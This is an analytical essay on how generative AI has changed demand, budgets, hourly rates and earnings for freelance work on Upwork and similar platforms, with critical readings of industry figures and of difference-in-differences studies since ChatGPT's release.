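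The work that employees give to freelancers won't necessarily broaden, even if their own jobs do. A marketer who starts writing her own scripts may hire a developer only for problems she can't solve, and those could be narrower and more technical than the work she used to send out. Task crossover inside firms could therefore lead them to employ more generalists while hiring more specialized freelancers on Upwork.

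### AI skills beside traditional skills

Upwork's annual skills report covers work that clients paid for, so it usefully supplements the evidence from messages and postings. Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) reported in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that demand for skills that explicitly mention AI grew by 109% in 2025, compared with 23% for the remaining skills. They measured demand by what freelancers earned on contracts with US clients, so a rise could come from more contracts, larger ones or higher rates.

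The 109% figure combines six skills. AI video generation and editing grew by 329%, AI integration by 178%, data annotation and labelling by 154%, AI image generation and editing by 95%, and chatbot development by 71%. The sixth skill is generative AI modelling. Clients are buying several kinds of AI work, including creative work, technical work and the fairly routine labelling of data that developers use to train models.

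Some of the fastest-growing skills could be small. Liu and colleagues included any skill with at least $100,000 in earnings during the year. A skill that grew 329% to reach that minimum would have started at about $23,000, less than one full-time freelancer might earn. The 23% also seems to describe the other fast-growing skills on their list, so it is not a good estimate of growth across the rest of Upwork.

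Traditional skills such as full-stack development (building the visible and hidden parts of a website), general virtual assistance, data analytics and graphic design remained the most sought after. In each of the six broad categories, most of the top ten skills were the same as the year before. Liu and colleagues conclude that AI skills supplement core work without replacing it, and that image and video generators have not reduced demand for illustration or editing.

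The rankings don't support that last claim very well. If earnings from every skill fell by a fifth, the top ten would stay the same. The rankings do show that AI skills haven't displaced most of the previous leaders, which is a weaker point but still useful to a graphic designer considering leaving the field.

Some of the growth in AI skills may be existing work under a new name. When an editor uses AI on a job listed as video editing, the job counts toward the traditional total, but the same job listed under the newer label would count toward the 329% increase. Relabelling probably doesn't explain all of the growth, since hardly any client wanted a language model integrated into their firm's software before 2023.

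### Cleaning up after AI

Some of the newest postings ask freelancers to fix work that AI did badly. Listings for cleaning up AI output rose 87%, according to Guardian figures repeated in September in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026). Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for this work. The growth is consistent with Huxiu's figures, which show that projects to repair or finish AI output rose 70% in a year.

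Cleaning up AI output counts as AI-related work, but unlike building a chatbot, it may not require the freelancer to use any AI. If a client drafts forty blog posts with AI and hires an editor to rewrite them because they sound robotic, the editor is doing ordinary editing.

The growth in cleanup work is a poor measure of how much work AI creates. Suppose a company that used to post ten writing jobs a year now generates all ten articles with ChatGPT, finds that three need fixing, and posts three cleanup jobs. Its AI-related postings have risen from zero to three, but its demand for writers has fallen by 70%. At another company, someone with no programming skills might use AI to build an app that the firm would never have paid for, then hire a developer to make it safe to use. Both companies would add to the 87%, although only the second has created new work for a freelancer.

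Cleanup work also requires someone who can spot the errors. A client can generate a contract in German without knowing any German, but the person who checks it has to know both German and contracts. Clients who hire people to correct AI therefore have a reason to want deep knowledge of one subject, and AI fluency may not matter much.

### Generalists or a fashionable word

One reading of the joint study is that clients are rebundling jobs, combining tasks they used to split among several people now that one person with AI can do them all. Clients have an obvious reason to do this, because hiring a copywriter, a designer and a developer means writing three postings, choosing from three sets of proposals, and getting three people to agree.

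Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) provides evidence that firms reorganise in this way. In interviews, people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. However, these companies had already chosen Anthropic's product, and changes to employees' roles may not extend to the jobs that firms give to freelancers.

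Clients may instead be adding a fashionable word to briefs they would have written anyway, since mentioning "AI" is easy and may make a business seem up to date. They may also be adding tasks they don't particularly want, because they no longer write the briefs themselves. Nadja Bellan-White, who runs the advertising agency M&C Saatchi in North America, said that 85% of the briefs her clients send are written with AI, which she found a little ridiculous, according to MarketingNews' *'Briefs' hechos con IA, ¿sí o no?* (2026). Bradley (2026), in *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat*, reported the same complaint from agencies more widely.

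Upwork's clients can have software draft their postings, as with advertising briefs, and Upwork's AI agent, Uma, then helps clients define the project, according to The AI Economy. If a client types one sentence and the software returns eight requirements, a researcher studying the postings will find new combinations of skills that nobody had in mind.

It seems unlikely that clients are only adding a fashionable word to descriptions of the same work. US clients more than doubled what they paid for AI skills in 2025, and in the joint study hourly contracts on AI-related work ran for about 41% more hours than comparable ones. Relabelling could still account for some of that, and clients with large projects may write longer briefs, which have more room for the word "AI".

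That is evidence that clients want AI work done, but much weaker evidence that they want generalists. Almost half of the AI-related IT postings in Vollna's count asked for experts. In an October 2025 survey of 349 business leaders, Liu and colleagues found that 77% said AI was increasing their need for "fractional" workers, who are hired for part of their time and bring specialised skills. The 77% is probably too high, because Upwork sells access to such workers and the question encourages agreement. Still, a company hoping to promote AI-savvy generalists would not have chosen that result. The most likely explanation for now is that AI has created some new combined jobs, like the shop owner's weekly report, but most clients still hire people for one thing they do well.

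Upwork has most of the data that could show whether clients are combining jobs or only changing how they word their postings. The most direct test would follow the same clients over time. A firm that used to hire a copywriter, a designer and a developer each spring has rebundled the work if it now hires one person for all three jobs. If it still hires three people but now mentions AI in every posting, only the wording has changed.

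Researchers could also compare what clients asked for with what freelancers delivered. On a fixed-price contract, the milestones and submitted files would show how many of the eight listed tasks the client paid for. Researchers could look at the hired freelancers' earlier contracts too, because clients who really wanted a generalist should more often choose people with past work in several fields, even when a specialist with similar ratings had applied.

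Upwork could estimate how much the drafting software contributes by comparing postings a client typed unaided with postings the same client drafted with AI. Offering the tool to a random half of clients would be a better test. If the postings from that half listed more skills but led to the same hires and hours, the extra skills would be padding.

Any of these tests would need postings unrelated to AI as a comparison. If the average AI-related posting went from four skills to six over three years, but the average for other postings went from four to five and a half, the increase would be only weak evidence of rebundling.

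## Budgets, hourly rates and hours on AI-related projects

In the joint study, AI-related jobs had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher and recorded hours about 41% higher, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Higher budgets and longer hours would be expected if clients are asking for more in each job. All three figures are adjusted for subcategory and month, according to Makhana Mornings, and the hours cover the first 90 days of a contract.

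A 52% increase adds $520 to a budget that would otherwise be $1,000, and a 1.5% increase adds 60 cents to an hourly rate that would otherwise be $40.

### Which jobs the figures cover

The price and hours data run through April 2026. OpenAI and Upwork dropped the top 1% of posted prices, a sensible precaution because clients type in the budgets themselves. If 99 clients offer $500 each and another enters $100,000 by mistake, the average budget is $1,495. But some very large budgets are real, and AI-related projects may well be overrepresented among them. If so, the true gap is a little larger than 52%.

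The hours figure covers only contracts on which the freelancer recorded time, which leaves out projects that a client cancelled after hiring. Suppose clients sign 100 AI-related contracts and 100 ordinary ones. Eighty of the AI-related contracts go ahead and average 28.2 hours, while 90 of the ordinary ones go ahead and average 20. The AI-related average is 41% higher among contracts with recorded hours, but 25% higher across all contracts signed. Firms trying something for the first time do seem more likely to change their minds, though AI projects may be no more likely to fall through than others.

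The 90-day limit could distort the comparison in either direction. For someone who works ten hours a week for a year, only about 129 of the 520 hours count. If AI-related contracts tend to last longer than others, the difference in total hours is greater than 41%. But a client rushing to launch a chatbot may fit into three months the hours that another would spread over six. The rushed contract would then show twice as many hours, although the total work is the same.

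Contracts that began after January had not run for 90 days by the end of April 2026. This probably did little to distort the comparison, because the month adjustment means a late start shortens the record for AI-related and ordinary contracts alike.

### How the adjustment works

A raw comparison of budgets would mix up AI with the kind of work, since AI-related postings are more common in some fields than in others. The adjustment compares an AI-related web development posting from March with other web development postings from March. It does the same across the other subcategories and months, then averages the gaps. A simple regression equation can do all of this in one step:

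log(budget) = b × AI + subcategory + month + error

AI is 1 for an AI-related posting and 0 otherwise, and b is the gap in budgets between AI-related and other postings. The subcategory term is the usual level of budgets for that kind of work, and the month term covers anything that raised or lowered budgets across the marketplace that month. The error is the variation left over after these terms.

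Because the equation uses the logarithm of the budget, it measures the gap as a percentage. An AI-related logo at $152 instead of $100 has the same gap as an AI-related website at $1,520 instead of $1,000. A 52% gap in budgets corresponds to a b of about 0.42, because e^0.42 is about 1.52. For the 1.5% gap in posted rates, b would be about 0.015, and for the 41% gap in recorded hours, it would be about 0.34.

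The month term matters because AI-related postings have become more common. If budgets were rising across Upwork, those on AI-related postings would look larger because more of these postings are recent.

Some subcategories affect the estimate more than others. One where every client wants a chatbot contributes almost nothing, because it has no ordinary postings to compare with. In a standard regression, a subcategory's weight is roughly its number of postings multiplied by the AI-related share and by the remaining share. For 1,000 postings, the weight is 250 if half are AI-related and 47.5 if only 5% are. An estimate of this kind is therefore a poor guide to pay for the purest AI work, such as building agents, where there may be few ordinary jobs in the same subcategory.

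Jobs with the same label can also differ widely. Upwork sorts work into broad domains, specialised areas within them (62 in its 2025 analysis) and finer task-level labels. The specialised area of graphic and presentation design could include both a $60 poster and a $6,000 set of brand guidelines. Adjusting for the label doesn't account for a job's size, its difficulty or how much money the client has, and differences in any of these could produce a gap in budgets.

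### Why the results do not add up to an earnings premium

Multiplying 1.015 by 1.41 doesn't reliably show that freelancers earn 43% more on AI-related hourly contracts, because the rates come from postings and the hours come from a different group of jobs, in which a client had hired someone. The rate they agreed on may differ considerably from the posted midpoint, particularly if clients are giving more weight to price when they choose whom to hire.

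Multiplying the average hourly rate by the average hours could give a misleading figure for average pay per contract, even if both averages described the same contracts. Suppose ordinary contracts all pay $40 an hour for 20 hours, or $800. Two AI-related contracts pay $20 and $61.20 an hour, and one lasts 10 hours and the other 46.4. Their average rate is 1.5% higher than that of ordinary contracts, and their average length is 41% greater. If the $20 contract is the longer one, the two pay $770 on average, slightly less than the ordinary contracts. If the $61.20 contract is longer, they pay about $1,520 on average, or 90% more.

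And even if freelancers did earn 43% more per contract, nearly all of the increase would be pay for extra time.

Longer contracts have an advantage because freelancers aren't paid for the time they spend looking for work. Someone who spends five unpaid hours winning a 20-hour contract at $40 an hour earns $800 for 25 hours, or $32 an hour. If she spends the same five hours winning a 28.2-hour contract at that rate, she earns about $34 an hour. But AI-related contracts may also be harder to win. If the longer contract took her 1.88 times as long to win, in line with the extra bids on Freelancer that Huxiu reported, she would earn $30 an hour.

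On a fixed-price job, the freelancer isn't paid for extra time. If the budget is 52% higher than on an ordinary job but the work takes 70% longer, the freelancer earns about 11% less per hour.

### Upwork's premium of more than 40%

Upwork has advertised much larger hourly premiums for AI work, of more than 40% in June 2025 and 34% in July 2026. Upwork called the first "another overwhelmingly positive augmentation effect from AI". Axios, which had the research first, took it as evidence that many workers were using generative AI to boost their pay. Upwork published the second with its annual research report on work, the *Future Workforce Index* by Brett and Liu (2026). Upwork did not mention in either announcement adjusting for the kind of work.

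A large premium for AI jobs can appear even when AI doesn't change anyone's rate. Suppose software work pays $60 an hour and writing pays $25, whether or not the job involves AI. If software makes up a larger share of AI jobs than of other jobs, AI jobs will have a higher average rate.

| | Software, at $60 | Writing, at $25 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs | 80% | 20% | $53 |
| Other jobs | 40% | 60% | $39 |

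In this example, the average AI job pays 36% more, but developers earn $60 and writers earn $25 whether or not the job involves AI. Adjusting for the kind of work would correctly show no AI premium. If AI jobs paid 1.5% more in both fields, their average pay would rise to about $53.80 and the overall gap to 38%, which is between Upwork's two figures.

Poor labelling is a less plausible explanation for the small gap the joint study found. Some AI-related postings probably mention AI only in passing, and including them would make any real premium look smaller. But even if half of the AI-related postings were ordinary jobs at ordinary rates, the gap for the rest would be only about 3%.

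The use of posted rates may explain more. A client who accepts the range that Upwork's drafting tool suggests may advertise an AI job at the usual rate for the field. If she hires an expert near the top of that range, the midpoint won't reflect the premium she pays. Freelancers who do AI work may also be more experienced and so earn more than their competitors on any job, and Upwork's comparison would include that difference in the AI premium.

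The adjustment may also remove too much. If AI enables a writer to move from $25 writing jobs to $60 software jobs, her hourly pay rises by 140%. Comparing pay within subcategories misses all of this gain, because she now earns the same as other people in software. The 1.5% is therefore the better guide for a freelancer who plans to stay in the same field. For one who might change fields, the larger figures include the higher pay in the new field, but she can earn it only if she is able to do the new job.

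AI-related jobs can also pay slightly more than other jobs while pay falls for both. According to Huxiu, Vollna's count of postings showed that the median upper limit of clients' hourly budgets for experts in writing, design, and sales and marketing was about $5 lower in 2025 than in 2024. If the usual rate in a field fell from $50 to $45, an AI-related job paying 1.5% more would pay $45.68, less than an ordinary job paid the year before. The study's month adjustment removes changes that affect both kinds of posting, so the 1.5% premium does not show whether AI lowered rates for everyone.

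### Why the budgets are larger

Clients might offer 52% more because they want more work done, they are richer, the work is harder, or they pay more for the same work. These explanations imply different rates and hours.

| Explanation | Posted hourly rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | About the same | Higher |
| Richer clients | Probably higher | Possibly higher |
| Harder work | Higher | Probably higher |
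| Higher pay for the same work | Higher | About the same |
| Result in the joint study | 1.5% higher | 41% higher |

The result on hours supports the explanation that projects became wider in scope. Clients who wanted a chatbot connected, tested and documented as well as built would need more of a freelancer's time, but not necessarily a more expensive freelancer.

The increases in hours and budgets are also fairly similar in size. If fixed-price AI projects took 41% more hours, as hourly ones did, a 52% higher budget would work out to only about 8% more per hour. This is a rough check rather than an estimate of pay, because the hours and budgets come from different sets of jobs.

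Clients may also hand over more of an AI project because nobody in the firm can share the work. Jennifer Brett, who runs Upwork's research institute, gave some support to this idea in an interview with Dunham (2026), *Stop hiring AI operators. Start hiring AI orchestrators instead*. She said that freelancers often meet early demand for skills that a company's staff haven't developed, when the company may be reluctant to pay for training and redesign roles. For example, a retailer with its own web developer might hire a freelancer to do half the work on an ordinary website but all the work on its first AI project.

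Recorded hours are an imperfect measure of scope, though. If AI lets a freelancer do each task in 30% less time, 41% more hours would mean about twice as much work. But the freelancer might spend the extra hours correcting a model's mistakes, in which case the client would get no more than on an ordinary job. Researchers would need to compare the finished work to know how much of the extra time produced more of it.

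#### Harder work

Some projects probably have larger budgets because the work is harder. Huxiu reported that in October 2026 an online retailer offered $2,000 for AI video work and asked applicants for previous advertisements and their click rates and returns on advertising spending. Generating a video is fairly easy now, but finding someone who can show that their videos sell things is much harder.

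Upwork's research also suggests that pay for simple and complex AI work is diverging. Dunham reported that earnings from simple tasks, such as drafting a social media post, fell 28% while the volume of such work grew. Freelancers who built AI into an existing workflow earned 45% more. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who sits on Upwork's Economic Advisory Council, argues in Upwork's July release that the value of AI is concentrated in complex work where people add expertise and judgement.

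These figures track changes over time, so they don't show how much more a complex AI job pays than an equally complex job without AI. But they are a reason to be cautious about the average of 1.5%. If half of AI-related postings offered 18% more than comparable jobs and half offered 15% less, the average gap would be 1.5%. A freelancer with rare skills could then earn much more than on comparable jobs, while someone selling AI-generated blog posts earned less.

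But if budgets were larger mainly because the work was harder, average hourly rates should have risen more than they did. Low-paid AI jobs would have to offset almost all of the increase on hard ones, and they would also tend to lower the average budget. Harder work therefore seems more likely to have added to the budget gap than to have caused most of it.

#### Higher pay for the same work

A client willing to pay 52% more for the same work at a fixed price would presumably also pay noticeably more by the hour. Higher pay for the same work is therefore the weakest of the four explanations, although clients who choose fixed prices may differ from those who pay by the hour. A restaurant owner who has never bought a chatbot may not know how long one takes to build. If she offers $1,500 and a freelancer finishes in an afternoon, the hourly data will not include his high effective hourly rate.

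#### Richer clients

Large companies may be more likely than small ones to want AI, and they post bigger projects of every kind. If they pay the usual hourly rate but need more work done, their projects would produce all three of the study's results without any effect from AI. Upwork is also trying to attract more large companies, and its enterprise business signed three new large customers, in healthcare, retail and technology, in the third quarter of 2026.

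Comparing each client's AI-related postings with the same client's other postings would test this. Suppose a bank posts two data projects in one month, one with AI and one without, for $3,000 each, and two cafés post ordinary data projects for $200 each. The three projects without AI average $1,133, so AI projects seem to have budgets more than two and a half times as large, even though the bank offered the same amount for both of its projects.

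A researcher could compare AI-related jobs with other jobs from the same client by adding a term for each client to the regression. If the budget gap then fell from 52% to 10%, differences between clients, such as how rich they are, would explain most of it. They would explain little if the gap stayed close to 52%. The comparison would rely on clients who had posted both kinds of job, so it would leave out anyone who used Upwork only once.

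A comparison of budgets could still be misleading, because a client may add AI only to its largest projects. A firm will probably ask for a chatbot in the job description for a new $10,000 website but not for a $300 repair. The website project then counts as AI-related because it is large, and AI may account for very little of its budget. To correct for this, researchers would have to compare jobs with similar deliverables or work out how much of each budget was for AI.

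### More contracts, lower earnings per contract

The joint study compares AI-related jobs with other jobs from the same period. Upwork's own figures, which track AI work from year to year, are less encouraging about pay.

New contracts in generative AI and creative production grew 90%, while average earnings per contract fell 13%. Huxiu dates both changes to the first quarter of 2026, but Upwork's July release describes them only as year-over-year changes, without specifying a quarter. If both figures cover the same contracts, total earnings rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65).

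This is consistent with the larger budgets in the joint study. If the average AI contract fell from $1,000 to $870 in a year, it would still be 52% larger than an ordinary contract worth $572.

The 13% fall could have happened without anyone taking a pay cut. Suppose 100 contracts averaged $500 one year. The next year, the same clients sign another 100 averaging $500, and new clients sign 90 smaller ones averaging $363. The overall average falls 13% to $435. Upwork suggested that simpler AI work may become less lucrative as it grows, which is plausible, but its figures don't distinguish between lower pay for the same job and a larger number of small jobs.

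Some of the small jobs may be parts of what used to be larger ones. Huxiu gives the example of a client who once paid an illustrator to draw a whole children's book. That client can now generate the pictures with AI, then hire someone to make the style consistent and prepare the files for printing. By August 2026, projects to repair or finish AI output in design and creative work had reached 7.9 times their 2023 level. Each such project could add a contract to Upwork's count while reducing what the client spends on illustration.

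The growth in AI-assisted professional services, 72% in volume and 22% in earnings, is harder to interpret because Upwork wrote only of "earnings rising 22%". Huxiu took this to mean total revenue. If that is right and volume means the number of contracts, earnings per contract fell by about 29%. But if the 22% refers to earnings per contract, total earnings more than doubled. An accountant deciding whether to offer AI services could draw very different conclusions from these two readings. Upwork could show which is correct by publishing the totals.

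Upwork also doesn't specify whether the 45% rise in freelancers' earnings from complex AI work came from higher hourly pay or more hours. If their hours rose by 41%, they would need only about 3% more per hour to earn 45% more.

Total spending on AI-related work has grown quickly. Upwork reported growth of 25% in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and Huxiu gives more than 40% for the following year. Together, those rates mean that spending rose by at least 75% in two years, if Upwork kept the same definition of AI-related work. However, the definition may have changed. For the 2026 research, Upwork used a language model to identify AI-related jobs and sort them by how freelancers used AI, and a change in that sorting could alter both the number of contracts and their average value.

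How much each freelancer gains from this growth depends on how many people share it. On Fiverr, the proportion of freelancers using AI tools rose from 63% in 2024 to 76% in 2025, according to Huxiu. If the number of people doing generative AI and creative work on Upwork doubled while their total earnings rose by 65%, each would earn about 17% less from it on average.

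## Before-and-after comparisons since ChatGPT

The joint study can't show how much work clients would have posted without AI. Economists have tried to estimate this by treating the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment. The release came with little warning, and ChatGPT could do far more of a copywriter's work than a structural engineer's. If demand for both occupations moved together before the release and diverged afterwards, ChatGPT is a plausible cause.

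### How the method works

Most research of this kind on freelance platforms uses difference-in-differences, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The method compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose that before ChatGPT's release, clients post 1,000 jobs for blog articles, which are exposed to AI, and 1,000 for building plans, which are not. After the release, they post 800 for articles and 950 for plans.

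effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

effect = (800 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −150

Postings for articles fell by 200, while postings for plans fell by 50 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The method assumes that article postings would have fallen by 50 anyway and attributes the other 150 to ChatGPT. That is about 16% of the 950 article postings expected without ChatGPT.

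Subtracting counts works here only because the groups started at the same size. If postings for plans had fallen by the same 5% from 10,000 to 9,500, the formula would show ChatGPT adding 300 postings for articles. Researchers therefore usually compare percentage changes, using an equation much like the one for budgets:

log(postings) = d × exposed × after + kind of work + month + error

"Exposed × after" is 1 for exposed work after the release and 0 for everything else. In the example, d is −0.17, which corresponds to the same 16% fall.

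The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, which economists call parallel trends. If companies had been losing interest in blogs, and articles would have lost 100 more postings than plans anyway, ChatGPT would account for only 50 of the 150.

Researchers can't observe how the groups would have moved in 2023 without ChatGPT, but they can check whether the groups moved alike before its release. They estimate the gap between the groups for each week or month and see whether it stays constant until the release. They can also pretend that ChatGPT came out in May 2022 and rerun the calculation on data from before the real release. If the pretend release appears to have a large effect, something else was driving the groups apart. Some researchers also shuffle the exposed and unexposed labels at random many times to see how often chance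 produces a gap as large as the real one.

A cause that affected only writers, and only from December 2022, would pass all of these checks.

### Writers and designers on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT was released, the writers and editors took 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the comparison group.

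They then repeated the exercise with two image generators released earlier in 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April and Midjourney in July. Freelancers who offered design, image editing and art took 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. This result makes the first more believable, because a coincidence that hurt writers in December is unlikely to have also hurt designers months earlier. In both cases, the groups being compared had followed similar trends beforehand. The researchers later wrote for Brookings that the losses kept growing through the end of the data.

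The 2% figure probably understates the loss of jobs. The share of writers who started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, a drop that Hui and colleagues put at roughly 10% of the earlier share. Those who did get work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply a fall of about 14% in the number of jobs. The mismatch seems to come from the transformation the researchers applied to the monthly job counts. It behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and can handle zeros, but its results approximate percentage changes only when the counts are well above one, and the average freelancer in the sample started a job only once every two or three months. The earnings figure has a similar problem.

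#### Top performers

Hui and colleagues found no sign that the best freelancers were safer than others, and some evidence that writers with higher past earnings lost more.

INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, greatly overstates how much more high earners lost. It quotes Hui as saying that every 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 0.5% drop in job opportunities and 1.7% drop in income. At that rate, a writer who had earned twice as much as a colleague would have lost a further half of her jobs. The paper contains a similar sentence, but its estimates are per unit of the logarithm of past earnings, and one unit means earning about 2.7 times as much. By those estimates, a writer who had earned $10,000 lost only about 1.2% more of her jobs, and 4% more of her income, than one who had earned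 $1,000.

Results for other measures of quality were mixed. Writers with Upwork's Top Rated badge lost about 4% of their jobs, compared with 1.7% for those without it, while the number of past jobs made no clear difference. The researchers could see badges only as they stood in April 2023, after some freelancers may have gained or lost them. They call the evidence that top freelancers suffered more "suggestive", which seems right, but there is stronger evidence that a good record didn't protect people.

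They offer several possible explanations. Weaker writers may have used ChatGPT to catch up, or top writers may have been doing work that AI could more easily replace. Top writers also charged more than others and did not lower their prices significantly, so clients could save more by replacing them.

All of this evidence is early. The data end about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the text results mostly reflect GPT-3.5, the original model behind ChatGPT, and clients who had less than half a year to learn what it could do.

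### Winners and losers among skills

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied job postings instead of freelancers. They collected more than three million postings from January 2021 to September 2023 from a large marketplace that asked to remain anonymous. They grouped the postings into 116 clusters by the skills clients listed, then sorted the clusters into three groups with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, overruling it where they disagreed.

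A skill was labeled substitutable if a non-expert could use a language model to do the work about as well as an expert. It was labeled complementary if a non-expert using the model would do noticeably worse, but an expert could use it to finish in half the time or less. The remaining skills were labeled unaffected, which is a little misleading because a skill could get that label even if the model saved experts 40% of their time.

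Postings for the 12 substitutable clusters, mostly writing and translation, fell by 24% relative to the 45 unaffected ones. Postings for the 59 complementary clusters fell by about 5%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Actual postings rose by 17% for unaffected skills and by about 12% for complementary skills. Postings for substitutable skills fell by 24% relative to those for unaffected skills, which implies an actual fall of about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). The paper puts this fall at 7% because it subtracts 17 from 24, but the growth factors should be multiplied.

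The change in demand varied widely between clusters. Relative to unaffected work, demand for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59%, and demand for writing about real estate by 52%. Blog writing, the largest affected cluster, fell by 20%. Demand for AI-powered chatbots rose by 179%, and demand for machine learning by roughly a quarter. Teutloff and colleagues advise caution with these figures, because some clusters may have been growing or shrinking before ChatGPT, and with 71 estimates a few will look large by chance.

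The loss of substitutable work was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less. Longer jobs also declined relative to unaffected work, but by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense if clients trust ChatGPT to write a product description but not three months of marketing copy.

#### Demand for experience

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *The Winners and Losers of Generative AI in the Freelance Job Market* (2025), says that demand for substitutable skills fell most for experienced workers, while demand for complementary skills fell for novices. The paper's estimates, converted to percentages, are consistent with this.

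| Experience the client asked for | Substitutable, relative to unaffected | Complementary, relative to unaffected | Unaffected, actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −17% | −15% | +34% |
| Intermediate | −24% | −3% | +14% |
| Veteran | −26% | −4% | +19% |

But the differences in the first column could easily be due to chance, according to the paper. The 15% fall for novices in complementary work is statistically significant. It is less certain that this fall is really larger than the 4% fall for veterans, because the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain that gap too.

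The falls are also relative to a comparison group in which postings for novices were growing rapidly. Postings for novices actually rose by about 14% in complementary work and about 10% in substitutable work. A beginner looking for writing jobs in 2023 would therefore have found slightly more postings for novices than before ChatGPT, although more people may have been applying.

Teutloff and colleagues suggest that firms gave ChatGPT to their own junior staff and then needed fewer junior freelancers. That would explain why demand for novices fell even though AI helps inexperienced workers the most in experiments. They can't test this explanation because their data don't cover what happens inside firms.

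The Oxford Internet Institute also said that generative AI "is not destroying freelance jobs", citing the rise in total demand after ChatGPT's launch. This is weak evidence, since demand might have risen faster without ChatGPT. The claim also looks less plausible now that postings on Upwork have fallen in almost every category.

### Other estimates, and where they disagree

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, analysed 1.6 million jobs posted on another large platform between September 2021 and August 2023. They divided the market into about 1,080 submarkets, classed as exposed those that needed skills close to what language models can do, and compared these with the rest. Postings in the exposed submarkets fell by about 20%, bids by 15%, and the total value of completed contracts by 27%. (The paper gives slightly larger figures because it reports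 log changes directly as percentages.) Demand fell faster than the supply of freelancers, so each remaining job attracted about 15% more bids.

Demirci and co-authors estimated that postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Both figures come from the summary in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Bangladesh. Liu, Xu and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of image generators on the platform they studied.

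In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) compared freelancers in 13 kinds of work with similar freelancers in construction design, where they expected ChatGPT to matter least. Translators took on 9% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, while web developers took on 6.4% more.

| Researchers | Data end | Exposed work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Writing and editing | 2% fewer jobs per freelancer, probably an underestimate |
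| Demirci and co-authors | Mid-2023 | Writing and coding | 21% fewer postings |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | August 2023 | Skills close to language models' abilities | 20% fewer postings |
| Teutloff and colleagues | September 2023 | Substitutable skills | 24% fewer postings |
| Qiao and colleagues | October 2023 | Translation | 9% fewer jobs per freelancer |

The three estimates based on postings are similar, even though the researchers defined exposed work in different ways. I would give little weight to the smaller figures per freelancer because they come from monthly records with many zeros.

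The studies agree that ChatGPT reduced demand for writing and translation, but they differ on programming. Demirci and co-authors found that demand for coding fell, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work. Qiao and colleagues estimated that demand for programming rose.

The choice of comparison group may explain the odd result. Ten of the 13 kinds of work gained relative to construction design, including photography, where freelancers took on 24% more jobs. It is hard to see how ChatGPT could have caused that. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which tends to hurt construction, so construction designers may have been losing work. If so, translators lost more than 9% of their jobs, and web developers may not have gained any.

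The same paper's estimate that developers' earnings rose by 66.5% deserves even less weight. Most freelancers earned nothing in a typical month, and the estimate uses a logarithmic scale, on which a move from nothing to $1,000 counts as an enormous increase.

### Whether better models had larger effects

Qiao and colleagues also estimated the additional effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. They expected it to depend on the kind of work, because AI both lowers a freelancer's costs and lets some clients do without her. In their model, the amount of work each freelancer sells is

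q = (S − (1 − a)c) / ((n + 1)b)

Here, a is the share of tasks AI can do, c is the cost of a job without AI, n is the number of freelancers, and b is how quickly the price falls as they offer more work. S is the most any client would pay, which falls as AI improves. A better model brings freelancers more work if it reduces their costs by more than it reduces S. For example, a translator gains if a model saves her $5 a job and lowers S by $3, but she loses if the next model saves her another $5 and lowers S by $8. The researchers call the point where gains turn into losses the inflection point.

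Business writers took on about 4% fewer jobs after the first ChatGPT came out, then lost roughly another 4% after GPT-4. Information security specialists gained about 11% in jobs after the first release and lost 6% after the second. Financial planners gained about 10% and then lost 3%. Marketing strategists took on more jobs after both releases.

The researchers' model predicts that no kind of work will go from losing to gaining, and they stress that none did. But only three kinds of work lost at first, so the prediction could have failed in only three cases.

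Before-and-after comparisons also can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of people having more time to use it. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that postings in exposed submarkets dropped by about a tenth immediately and then kept falling month after month. If clients were still discovering ChatGPT in April 2023, a comparison would attribute some of the resulting drop to GPT-4 and overstate the damage it did.

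So the effects on writing grew during 2023, and GPT-4 may be part of the reason. There is no comparable estimate for later models. Journals published some of these papers in 2025, and Liu, Xu and colleagues have revised theirs since, but all the data end by October 2023.

New data would only partly fix this, because unaffected work is becoming harder to find. Teutloff and colleagues could treat graphic design as unaffected by ChatGPT in 2022, and dropping it from the comparison group barely changed their results. Treating it as unaffected would be hard to defend with 2026 data. If AI reduced demand for articles by 30% and for the comparison work by 20%, difference-in-differences would show a drop of only about 12%.

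### What could distort the estimates

#### Freelancers who change fields

Displaced writers may start competing for work in the comparison group, which would make the method understate the effect on writers. Suppose writers' monthly earnings fall from $1,000 to $800, and those of other freelancers from $1,000 to $950. The method subtracts the second drop from the first and estimates a loss of $150. But if competition from former writers caused $30 of the other freelancers' drop, they would otherwise have earned $980, and the true effect on writers is a loss of $180.

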